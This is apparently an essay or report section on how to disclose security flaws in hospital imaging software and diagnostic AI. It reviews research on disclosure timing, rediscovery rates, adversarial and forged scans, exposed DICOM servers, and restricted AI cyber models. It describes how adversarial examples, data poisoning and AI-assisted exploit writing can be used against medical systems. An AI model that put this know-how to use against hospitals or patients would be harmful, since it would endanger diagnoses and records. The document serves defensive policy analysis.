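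Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, did have a comparison group. They used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly anything sent to them is suspicious. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched the recordings for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, including some that were still secret at the time. They found attacks on only 44.

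The researchers compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones. They estimated that disclosing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that a patch then removed 0.48. These estimates would strongly support coordinated disclosure if they were correct, but the paper's table records a fall in attacks on published flaws between two of the periods, from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, as a rise. Correcting that entry and a few smaller errors lowers the effect of disclosure to about 0.27 and the effect of a patch to almost nothing. The remaining disclosure effect comes entirely from a fall in attacks on secret flaws, not from a rise in attacks on published ones.

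A second method in the same paper, which Arora and colleagues considered more robust, gave an estimate of only 0.11 extra attacks a day from disclosure. It also suggested that a patch increased attacks by 0.17 a day. The honeypot data are therefore weak evidence that disclosure slightly increases attacks on average, and they don't establish whether patches reduce attacks.

The paper's figures on timing are more useful. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Attackers can study a patch to see what the manufacturer changed, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

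### Immediate and coordinated disclosure

In an article for LSE Business Review, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra describe analysing 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws published through full disclosure with those published through coordinated disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more firms, but they ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

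Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended sooner because firms had put countermeasures in place sooner, and attackers then moved on to other flaws. They warn against reading the study as a case for coordinated disclosure. Their earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure. But *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure had a greater effect when many flaws came out together, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff.

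The study can help a researcher decide whether to warn a manufacturer before publishing, but not whether to publish at all, because all these flaws eventually became public. An unchanged total doesn't mean attackers would have made as many attempts if the flaw had stayed secret.

Finders who announce a flaw immediately often hope to make the manufacturer hurry. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether this works. Arora and colleagues' honeypot paper reports that the same researchers had concluded in 2005 that early disclosure led manufacturers to release patches earlier. It also cites evidence that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed flaws in their products, which gives them a reason to respond. St. Jude's quick patch after the short-seller's report fits this pattern.

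Finders can also apply some of this pressure without disclosing a flaw immediately, by giving the manufacturer a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how long that deadline should be. Security companies have also paid finders to report flaws privately, for up to $10,000 according to Bilge and Dumitras, and used the flaws to build filters that block attacks. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, found that attackers were just as likely to exploit flaws disclosed this way, but did so later and less often. In the later journal version, Ransbotham and colleagues also reported a lower risk of exploitation. Finders chose whether to sell, so the flaws they sold may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the results.

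An example shows why it matters so much how quickly users install patches. Suppose a manufacturer takes 90 days to write a patch after a private warning, but only 30 under public pressure. Attackers who learn of the flaw from its publication take 40 days to start if there is no patch and 16 if there is one, as in the honeypot study. One user installs the patch after 10 days and another after four years. The table shows how many days each user is open to attack, counting from the day the finder discovers the flaw.

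| When attackers learn of the flaw | Disclosure | Installs after 10 days | Installs after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its publication | Coordinated | 0 | 1,444 |
| From its publication | Full | 0 | 1,450 |
| Before the finder does | Coordinated | 100 | 1,550 |
| Before the finder does | Full | 40 | 1,490 |

If attackers already know about the flaw, full disclosure reduces the fast user's exposure by 60 percent and the slow user's by 4 percent. If they don't, it makes almost no difference to either. These results assume the manufacturer fixes the flaw faster after full disclosure. If the fix took 90 days under either policy, full disclosure would expose the fast user to 60 days of attacks that coordinated disclosure would have avoided.

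Users who are slow to install patches also remain at risk if attackers keep trying old flaws, as they often did in the honeypot study. The flaws that attackers were still trying after a patch was available had been public for 868 days on average.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else finds it. In 2014, a Google employee and a Finnish security firm independently found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Individual cases like this don't show how common rediscovery is.

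Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws in OpenSSL, Android and the browsers Chrome and Firefox. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. They also cite a 2005 study by Andy Ozment that found a rate of just under 8 percent in Microsoft's security bulletins.

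*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a group's private collection of exploits, programs that make use of a flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that 40 percent of the flaws became public over the collection's lifetime. The chance that someone would independently discover a given flaw was under 1 percent in the first 90 days and 5.7 percent within a year. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. The collection was small and may have been unusual.

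Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports from people searching popular software, often for a reward, whereas Ablon and Bogart measured how soon a flaw held in secret became publicly known. Ablon and Bogart's method would have missed a second attacker who found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Bilge and Dumitras's figure of 312 days shows that attackers can keep flaws secret for a long time, so 5.7 percent probably underestimates how often anyone finds the same flaw. Herr and Ablon (2017) pointed out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the period also matters. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, the chance of independent discovery over five years would be about 25 percent.

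Even so, these rates make it hard to believe that attackers will soon find any given flaw themselves. Eric Rescorla went further in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, arguing that finding flaws barely improved the overall quality of software, so the benefits didn't justify the harm from disclosure. If a product has thousands of flaws and attackers are unlikely to find the one a researcher reports, publishing it may give them an attack they wouldn't have had. But attackers had already found the 18 flaws in Bilge and Dumitras's study, and users couldn't install patches for them until the manufacturers knew about them.

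Rediscovery rates for Chrome may be a poor guide to hospital software, because far more people search a popular browser for flaws than search a small medical company's archive software. A flaw in hospital software might therefore stay secret longer, which would make publishing it more useful to attackers. The manufacturer would also be less likely to hear about the flaw from anyone else, so a private report would be more valuable.

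### AI and the time left for patching

People have long complained that attackers react too fast. An old InternetNews article, *Are Bug Disclosures Helping or Hurting?*, reported a claim by IBM's X-Force team that 80 percent of published flaws had an exploit within 24 hours. But exploit code may never be used in an attack, and the honeypot study recorded attacks on only about 13 percent of the flaws it covered. Bilge and Dumitras found exploits in the field within 30 days of disclosure for 42 percent of the flaws they tracked.

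Attackers sometimes start before a flaw is published. *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops*, a 2026 study by the security company GreyNoise, covered 103 days of internet traffic aimed at network equipment from 18 manufacturers. Of the 104 surges it identified, 68 came before the publication of a flaw in the same manufacturer's products, by a median of 11 days. GreyNoise says statistical tests ruled out coincidence. But a surge doesn't prove that the people behind it knew about the flaw published later, and researchers could have caused some of the traffic. A hospital could treat a surge as a warning to watch its equipment more closely, but it would not know which flaw to look for.

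AI tools that find flaws are likely to make rediscovery more common, because a defender and an attacker who run similar models on the same code may well find many of the same errors. Herr and colleagues collected their data years before such tools existed, so their rediscovery rates may be much too low for software that people now search with AI.

When the chance of rediscovery in 90 days is under 1 percent, a researcher can give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw with little risk that an attacker will find it in the meantime. If AI raised that chance to 20 percent, somebody else would find one flaw in five before users were warned. Shorter deadlines would then make sense, but only for manufacturers that could meet them. Anthropic's early count for Mythos, in which reported flaws far outnumbered patches, suggests that many couldn't.

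AI can also shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. To attack people who haven't installed a patch, someone has to compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what was wrong, and write an exploit. Models that are good at reading and writing code can do much of this work, and they are most helpful to people who couldn't do it alone. The honeypot study's 16-day average comes from a time when people had to do this work by hand. Developers who limit access to their strongest models may delay this change, but hospitals can't count on having two weeks to install a patch.

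Security staff also have more flaws to deal with. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* counts 48,185 published in 2025, up 20.6 percent from the year before, or about 132 a day. Most of these don't affect any given hospital, but someone has to work out which ones do. If full disclosure is more harmful in busy periods, as the alert data suggest, the harm may be greater now than when Ransbotham and Mitra did their study.

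### Why hospitals may fare worse

The 960 firms in that study were clients of a security company that monitored their networks and could respond when a flaw was published. Many hospitals have less help, so the evidence that attacks end sooner after full disclosure may not apply to them, though the evidence that attacks start sooner probably does. Ransbotham and Mitra warned that poorer or less sophisticated parts of society may bear more of the harm from disclosure.

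Medical devices can take years to patch. Most eligible Abbott pacemakers still lacked the new firmware more than four years after its release, so their patients were at least as badly off as the slow user in the table. An image archive should be easier to update because no patient has to visit a clinic, but hospitals often neglect archives too. Once a manufacturer stops supporting an old scanner, the hospital may never get a patch for it.

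The risk to a hospital also depends on who else uses the flawed software. If a scanner runs on Windows and the flaw is in Windows, attackers may lose interest once most businesses have installed the patch, which helps hospitals that haven't installed it yet. Only hospitals and clinics use PACS products, so if most of them are slow to patch a flaw in one, attackers have no reason to stop exploiting it.

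When no patch exists, hospital staff can still isolate or disconnect a vulnerable machine, sometimes on the day they hear about the flaw. Publication therefore helps a hospital more when the report includes a temporary protection that staff can apply themselves.

### Flaws in code and weaknesses in learned models

A coding error is usually in one part of a program, and the manufacturer can correct it without changing much else. A diagnostic model's vulnerability to adversarial examples is spread across the millions of numbers it learned in training, so the developer can't fix it by correcting a faulty line. Adversarial training only partly fixes it, and the developer must then retest the whole model because retraining may change how it reads any patient's scan.

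Ordinary programs and learned models can both inherit a weakness from something their developers share. Heartbleed affected many products because they all used OpenSSL. Once OpenSSL's developers corrected the error, the makers of those products could install the new version. Diagnostic models from different companies may similarly share public pre-training, which often helped Bortsova and colleagues' attacks transfer from one model to another. But nobody can offer those companies a corrected pre-trained network that is safe to build on.

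Without a patch, publishing an attack on a model could make attacks start sooner but not end them. In the software studies, attackers gave up when countermeasures stopped their attacks from working. An insurer could have a similar effect by changing how it checks claims, but if it changes nothing, fraudsters can keep using the same method for years.

Rediscovery rates for software flaws, such as errors in a browser, don't transfer well to medical imaging AI either. Anyone who runs a standard public attack on an unprotected classifier will probably succeed, so the chance of rediscovering this weakness is close to 100 percent. The chance might be low in any one year for a new forgery method, such as CT-GAN in 2019, because few people have both the skill and the interest to develop one.

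The differences also explain why researchers can't simply repeat the software studies for medical AI. Attacks on a software flaw often share a pattern that a detection system can look for in the traffic of hundreds of firms. An altered scan arrives as an ordinary scan, and each one is different. Hospitals could adapt the honeypot by placing decoy scans of invented patients in their archives. Doctors would have no reason to edit these scans, so any change to their content would deserve investigation. If enough hospitals did this, researchers could see whether tampering increased after a new paper came out. But the decoys wouldn't reveal a patient who alters his own X-ray at home and sends it to an insurer.

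## Misuse on record

Until hospitals set such traps, evidence of tampering has to come from incident databases, official warnings, court reports and the news. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone outside research altered a patient's scan to change a diagnosis, or used an adversarial example against an AI product in clinical use. Court files or regulators' records could still contain a case that no one has noticed.

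### Looking for a confirmed attack

Official warnings about altered scans rely on experiments. The US health department (HHS) used CT-GAN's results to explain the danger in *Medical Device Image*. The OECD, which monitors harm from AI internationally, lists security threats to language models in radiology as a hazard, not an incident, in *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025). Early news coverage of the CT and mammogram experiments, such as The HIPAA Journal's *Malware Alters CT Scans and Creates and Removes Tumors* and Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, also reported no real attacks.

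The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Journalists, users and researchers submit the cases, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). By March 2026 it contained 1,366 incidents, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the database for incidents caused by adversarial examples and found no evidence of any (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023). *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) later analysed eight cases from the database and classed two as adversarial. Either case may have been a researcher's demonstration, because the label describes the technique, not who used it.

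One website, AI Security Wire, claims that someone attacked a hospital's AI. Its *Incident Report* describes adversarial changes to an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England, which the trust supposedly confirmed in May 2026. The article is unsigned and doesn't name the trust or the company that made the software. It says the trust notified NHS England and two regulators, but there seems to be no public statement from any of them and no independent news coverage. A first attack of this kind would probably have drawn wide attention, so the claim shouldn't count as a confirmed case.

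The X-ray story could still be true, because NHS trusts can take a long time to disclose even the effects of a famous attack. Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reports that another trust has confirmed that its patients' data was stolen in a 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory company. If the X-ray story is true, patients may have come to little harm, since the article about it says that radiologists also reviewed the cases.

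### How a case could go unnoticed

A doctor who finds a tumour that an earlier scan didn't show will usually suspect an oversight or a fast-growing cancer. To discover tampering, someone would have to compare the stored scan with an untouched copy, which may not exist. If the hospital blamed its AI for the mistake, an incident database might list the case as an ordinary error.

Attacks on software can also go unnoticed among its normal mistakes. Suppose a hospital's AI reads the scans of 200 cancer patients a year and misses the cancer in about 20 of them. That number would typically vary by about four in either direction by chance, so if an attacker caused three more misses, the annual total wouldn't look unusual.

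Insurance fraud can be even harder to detect, because the patient who submits a false scan has good reason to keep quiet. An insurer that catches the fraud may refuse to pay and take no further action.

### Ransomware and stolen records

Other attacks on health care are common. According to Healthcare in Europe, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. Healthcare providers in the European Union had at least 289 security incidents in 2024, and ransomware caused an estimated 71 percent of those that disrupted patient care.

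Figures for radiology are much poorer. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the imaging informatics society SIIM, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which nobody can check without the data. Individual cases do become public, such as a hacking incident at Triad Radiology in mid-2025 that affected more than 11,000 patients, but AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* news page carried that story only in February 2026.

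Ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid, whereas someone who alters a scan needs to keep it secret. Public records therefore probably exaggerate how much more common ransomware is than tampering. But ransomware is still likely to be far more common, since a gang can use the same method on any hospital without knowing anything about medicine.

Some attackers want to cause damage rather than make money. The blog Telecare Aware describes an attack on the device maker Stryker in which Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, wiped tens of thousands of systems. Handala had a political motive and broke into a medical company, but it chose to destroy systems openly rather than do something subtler, such as falsify diagnoses.

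### Imaging servers open to the internet

Many attackers wouldn't have to break in to reach medical scans. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the internet for DICOM servers in January 2026 and found 6,646, then removed 2,625 that looked like decoys or other false hits. Of the rest, 3,979 accepted connections without encryption or a login, and 1,551 of these ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

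TrendAI, which published *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, had counted 3,627 exposed servers a few weeks earlier, a third of them in the United States. Only five used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Yazdanmehr (2023) reported in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* that more than 59 million records were accessible on such servers.

| Period | Who counted | Exposed servers | Treatment of false hits |
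|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yazdanmehr | 3,806 | Removed by an undisclosed method |
| November and December 2025 | TrendAI | 3,627 | Removed after checks on each server's responses |
| January 2026 | Yaben and colleagues | 3,979 | Removed by a published method |

These counts suggest that the problem hasn't become much smaller since 2023, but the small differences between them don't establish a trend because the counting methods differed. Yaben and colleagues' unfiltered total would have falsely suggested that the problem had grown by about three quarters.

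An open server could let a stranger replace scans as well as copy them. Yaben and colleagues didn't test this, because they avoided touching patient records. They linked only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, but their method for identifying owners was incomplete. Some of the other servers may belong to research laboratories or vets.

The team also ran two decoy servers for 324 days, one at a university and one with a cloud company in Frankfurt. Visitors tried 15 times to extract patient records in bulk, and each time they received the records of all 50 invented patients. Twelve attempts came from an academic institution that says it scans the internet only for harmless purposes. Two came from a private network in Germany and one from a commercial hosting company.

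Yaben and colleagues report no attempt to alter a scan, but their decoys were a weak test of whether attackers would try. The software imitated only part of a real imaging server, and the search engine Shodan had publicly identified both machines as decoys. Of the 131 addresses that checked whether a decoy was working, very few went on to ask for records. Skilled attackers may have recognised the decoys and left. An attacker who wants to change one patient's diagnosis also has no reason to target a server that holds only other patients' records.

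### Fraud with medical images

Kurt Spear, who investigates fraud at the Pennsylvania health insurer Highmark, said that AI fraud was starting to appear, according to RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*. Highmark is adding software that looks for anomalies in medical images down to single pixels. The hospital and insurance group UPMC and the agency that runs Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme said they hadn't seen many AI-generated fraud attempts. None of the three described a claim that relied on a forged scan.

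Trade reports are more alarming. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes health insurers' growing defences against synthetic fraud. *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning that AI is behind a major rise in insurance fraud generally. Companies that sell fraud detection benefit from such warnings, and a general rise in fake claims doesn't show that any involve fake scans.

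A fraudster may not need a scan if the insurer pays on the basis of the written report. As RecentlyHeard points out, a chatbot can write the paperwork for a procedure that never took place. Researchers at the University at Buffalo have built a tool to recognise AI-written radiology reports, which tend to be wordier than a doctor's.

Forged images could also deceive courts and journals. Tordjman warned of lawsuits over invented fractures, but The Straits Times' coverage of his study included no example of one. Settled claims leave little public record, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that such fraud is rare.

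### How people attack machine learning in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues began their work after a 2022 seminar where people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Academic papers usually assume that attackers do something much more elaborate and compute gradients, as in the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind the attacks on diagnostic classifiers.

To see what attackers did in practice, the team obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

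This evidence has a gap because the sample contained only pages that the software couldn't classify confidently. The software would have confidently classified a fully successful adversarial example as harmless, and nobody would have sent it for checking. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they couldn't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

A good explanation for why attackers wouldn't bother is that criminals choose the working method that takes the least money and time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 attempts but submitted its solution last. The third-place team needed 608 attempts and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers would usually call the winning team's attack better because it used fewer attempts, but a criminal in a hurry might prefer the other one.

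A model is also rarely the only obstacle. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get past all of them. An insurer's fraud department may compare a claim with the patient's history and the clinic's past billing, so the claim could still be rejected even if the scan misleads the image software.

Later work mostly agrees. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial cloud services whose models the attacker couldn't inspect. The attacks worked less well there than in earlier papers, which had claimed success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade intrusion-detection software, but it relies on Apruzzese and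 colleagues for this claim, so it isn't independent evidence.

Elaborate attacks could be more attractive in medical imaging than in phishing. A phisher earns little from each page and can try thousands, whereas a single scan might support a large insurance claim. Attackers can also practise on diagnostic models built from public parts. AI systems that write code have reduced the time needed to compute an adversarial example, which weakens the argument that such attacks take too much effort.

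### What follows if attackers prefer simpler methods

CT-GAN's code has been public since 2019, and programs for computing adversarial examples are also public, but no misuse of either has been confirmed. No public case supports the prediction that releasing them would quickly lead to false diagnoses. If hardly anyone has used the published attacks, publishing them has done little harm so far, and the same reasoning applies to attacks on pacemakers.

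By the same reasoning, the defences can't have prevented many attacks either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences against adversarial examples dealt with abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. The defences are also unlikely to have deterred many attackers, because few hospitals seem to have installed any.

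Publication may have helped indirectly, because a hospital that reads about forged scans and takes its image server off the internet also protects its patients' records from theft. But the number of open servers suggests that this hasn't happened on a large scale. Even after Yaben and colleagues notified those responsible, fewer than 5 percent of their before-and-after observations showed a meaningful reduction in risk, and some of those changes may have been coincidence. Most of the manufacturers they contacted were sceptical or blamed their customers.

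Both conclusions could change if the simpler methods stopped working. If insurers began to catch AI-written reports reliably, fraudsters would have more reason to forge the scans as well. Papers that had been harmless for years would then become useful to them, and the defences that other researchers had built in the meantime would face real attacks for the first time.

### A rare attack on one person

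*Hospital viruses* reports that the researchers who built CT-GAN also worried about attacks that might happen only once. They thought someone could convince a presidential candidate of a serious illness, so that the candidate would leave the race to seek treatment. A few years without a known case are weak evidence about the danger of such an attack.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how little. Suppose attacks happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and a share $q$ of them becomes public. The chance of hearing about none in $T$ years is

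$$e^{-\lambda q T}$$

which falls to 5 percent when $\lambda q T$ is about 3. Seven years have passed since CT-GAN appeared. If every attack became public, this silence would be good evidence against a rate higher than about 0.4 a year, or three attacks in the whole period. If only one attack in ten became public, there could have been as many as 30. These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although forging a scan has become much easier since 2019.

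How much the danger matters depends on the harm from each attack as well as the rate of attacks. Thirty false insurance claims would cost some money, while one false diagnosis could remove a candidate from an election. A hospital with a limited budget should still deal with ransomware first, since it disrupts care every year. When the hospital treats a head of government, it can also take precautions that would be too expensive to take for every patient, such as repeating an alarming scan on a second machine that isn't connected to the network.

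Publication probably makes little difference to an intelligence service planning such an attack, since it could hire people to develop the method. A hospital employee with a grudge against one patient is more likely to need a ready-made tool, and may already have a login to the imaging system. The lack of recorded cases does not show how many such people there are.

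## Giving attack details only to defenders

A disgruntled hospital employee with a login can use a ready-made forgery tool only if someone has released one. Researchers could try to keep such tools from attackers by sharing them only with defenders. Coordinated disclosure does this for a limited time, and restricted release may do it permanently. Both approaches require that researchers know who the defenders are and that the defenders can act on what they learn.

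### Reporting a flaw in an imaging product

Suppose a researcher finds that a PACS lets anyone on the hospital network replace a stored scan without a password. She first has to give the manufacturer enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. Health-ISAC is a non-profit through which hospitals and health companies warn each other about cyberattacks. Its *Medical Device Security* links to manufacturers' security pages, where she can find out how to report the problem.

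The manufacturer works out which versions have the flaw and starts on a fix. If it doesn't reply, or if several companies' products have the same flaw, the researcher can ask CISA to coordinate. CISA contacts the companies, tries to agree on a publication date, and publishes an advisory. If a company doesn't respond, CISA's disclosure policy lets it publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach the company. This puts some pressure on the manufacturer without giving attackers the details on the first day.

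Because a PACS is a medical device, the FDA can assess the danger to patients, issue a public warning and press for a recall. The manufacturer has to check that the patched PACS still stores and displays every kind of scan properly. When the advisory comes out, each hospital has to find out whether it runs an affected version, protect it until it can be patched, and schedule the patch for a time when doctors can manage without the PACS.

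Coordinated disclosure gives the manufacturer a head start but usually gives hospitals none, because attackers can read the advisory on the same day hospitals do. The manufacturer could warn its customers privately a few weeks earlier, but someone among hundreds of customers might well leak the warning.

Publicity can also mislead patients. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, says news stories sometimes distort a flaw's impact and cause panic. For example, patients could have panicked and unplugged their transmitters after the St. Jude report.

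### What US and EU law require of manufacturers

US manufacturers of new connected devices must by law prepare for such reports. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), Congress added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices in December 2022. The section applies when a manufacturer submits a "cyber device" for FDA review before selling it. In a post on a professional forum, Alavoodin, a regulatory specialist, lists three main requirements: a plan for managing the device's security after it goes on sale, processes that give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and a list of its software components. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to health organisations, also lists a procedure for coordinated disclosure and says the requirements took effect on 29 March 2023.

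The component list could save hospitals a lot of time. If someone finds another flaw like Heartbleed in a widely used library, a hospital that has the lists can look up which of its machines contain the library. But the law does little for machines that manufacturers submitted before it took effect, and a hospital may keep those for many more years.

The FDA explains what it expects from manufacturers in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025. The change was mostly administrative. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the new version updated references to an old quality rule to cite its successor. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are non-binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow them because the FDA decides whether they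 can sell their products. The consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA's inspection manual, in effect since February, also has a section on cybersecurity.

The FDA has also begun to ask about attacks on AI itself. It published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. The security company Blue Goat Cyber, which still called the guidance a draft in August 2026, says its examples of threats include data poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial examples). In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's questions on subjects such as data poisoning, even about products whose only connection is a USB port. If published attacks prompt such questions, they can lead to changes in products even when no hospital has read the papers.

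In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act more explicitly requires developers of high-risk AI to take appropriate measures against attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. However, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so until then protection against these attacks will depend mostly on the device rules. Health-ISAC (2025) reports that the European Commission intends to rely on the AI Act together with those rules.

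### When there is nobody to notify

Coordinated disclosure works less well when an attack transfers between models. Even if Ghosh and colleagues had warned the developers of the six models they tested, those developers couldn't have warned the makers of every other model the attack might work on.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules and use a standard report form. Developers would run programmes to receive reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who kept to the rules. Better infrastructure would pass reports to everyone a flaw might affect. A researcher who misled six vision-language models could then send one report, which a coordinator could forward to developers she had never heard of.

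The coordinator would still have to know which medical products are built on which models. A component list could include the public pre-trained network that a developer used to build its diagnostic model, so hospitals would know when a new attack on that network concerned them. But Bortsova and colleagues advised developers to keep this detail private, because it also helps an attacker choose a substitute model. The developer could give the list only to the coordinator and the FDA, which would preserve most of the benefit.

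Defenders who receive a report may not be able to fix the flaw. In that case, the researcher should ask how long it will take to add human checks or image filters, and set her publication deadline accordingly. She can also publish the warning immediately and withhold only the code.

Health organisations are starting to work together on AI security. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit standards organisation, has brought together nearly 100 leaders from hospitals, insurers and industry. They plan to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including a risk assessment tool and playbooks. Health-ISAC has worked with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics to study the dangers of the most capable AI models.

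Both efforts mainly address AI that can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. A playbook can help a hospital prepare, but somebody still has to receive a report about a weakness in diagnostic models, reproduce it and find out which products are affected. Health-ISAC already has contacts at the manufacturers, so it could do this if it had staff who could test models.

### Sharing code and scans with selected researchers

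A group that wants to restrict a forgery method can share some of its material more widely than the rest. The researchers with the rib-fracture network could publish the results of their trial with radiologists, so that hospitals and insurers know about the danger. They could give the altered scans to laboratories that sign an agreement, as Zhou and colleagues offered to do with their mammograms. They could keep the trained weights to themselves, because the scans alone would be enough for most tests of detectors.

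If another team needed new forgeries, as Zingarini and colleagues did, the rib-fracture group could run the network for them. The team would send genuine scans and get altered ones back, and the group would have a record of who asked for what. But the group would have to keep the service running for years after its grant ended, which few university groups could promise.

### AI models for vetted defenders

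AI companies began doing something similar on a much larger scale in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos can turn the software flaws it finds into working attacks. TechTarget reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A PACS manufacturer could use such a model to find flaws in its own software, but a criminal with little training could also use it to break into the archive.

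Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April instead of releasing it publicly. The announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists technology companies such as Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services as partners. Hospitals wanted to join too, and Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that "Healthcare systems need to be at the table."

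At first, the agreements also limited what partners could tell others. *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* (Becker's Hospital Review) says Anthropic loosened these terms in May, after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider them. Anthropic said the partners had wanted confidentiality. Until the change, a partner might have known about a danger to hospitals without being free to warn them.

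In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists healthcare among the newly represented industries but names no hospital or device maker. So organisations in the health sector have access, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them makes scanners or PACS software.

OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes health systems among the defenders OpenAI wants to help, but not among its priorities, which are water and electricity suppliers, local governments and smaller banks. Some hospitals may benefit from a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among public organisations, including public hospitals.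 The pilot begins with public-sector and water-system defenders, and private hospitals would need to get help another way.

Giving manufacturers access to restricted models may help patients more than giving it to hospitals, which usually can't patch a PACS themselves. Hospitals would benefit more from using the models to check their own settings, for instance to find an image server that accepts connections from the internet. Small hospitals without security specialists could get this help from a security company. OpenAI says in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it is making its restricted models available through such companies' products and services.

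### How much time restriction buys

Giving attack details only to defenders mainly delays attackers who could use a published tool but couldn't build one themselves, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". They have to wait until someone else releases an equivalent tool. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time to protect their systems.

The delay will probably be short for the AI models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) gives the same range for Chinese firms to catch up. These are forecasts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing its model is exceptional. Many hospitals keep their machines for ten years, but if the forecasts are roughly right, hospitals have about a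 year to deal with flaws in those machines.

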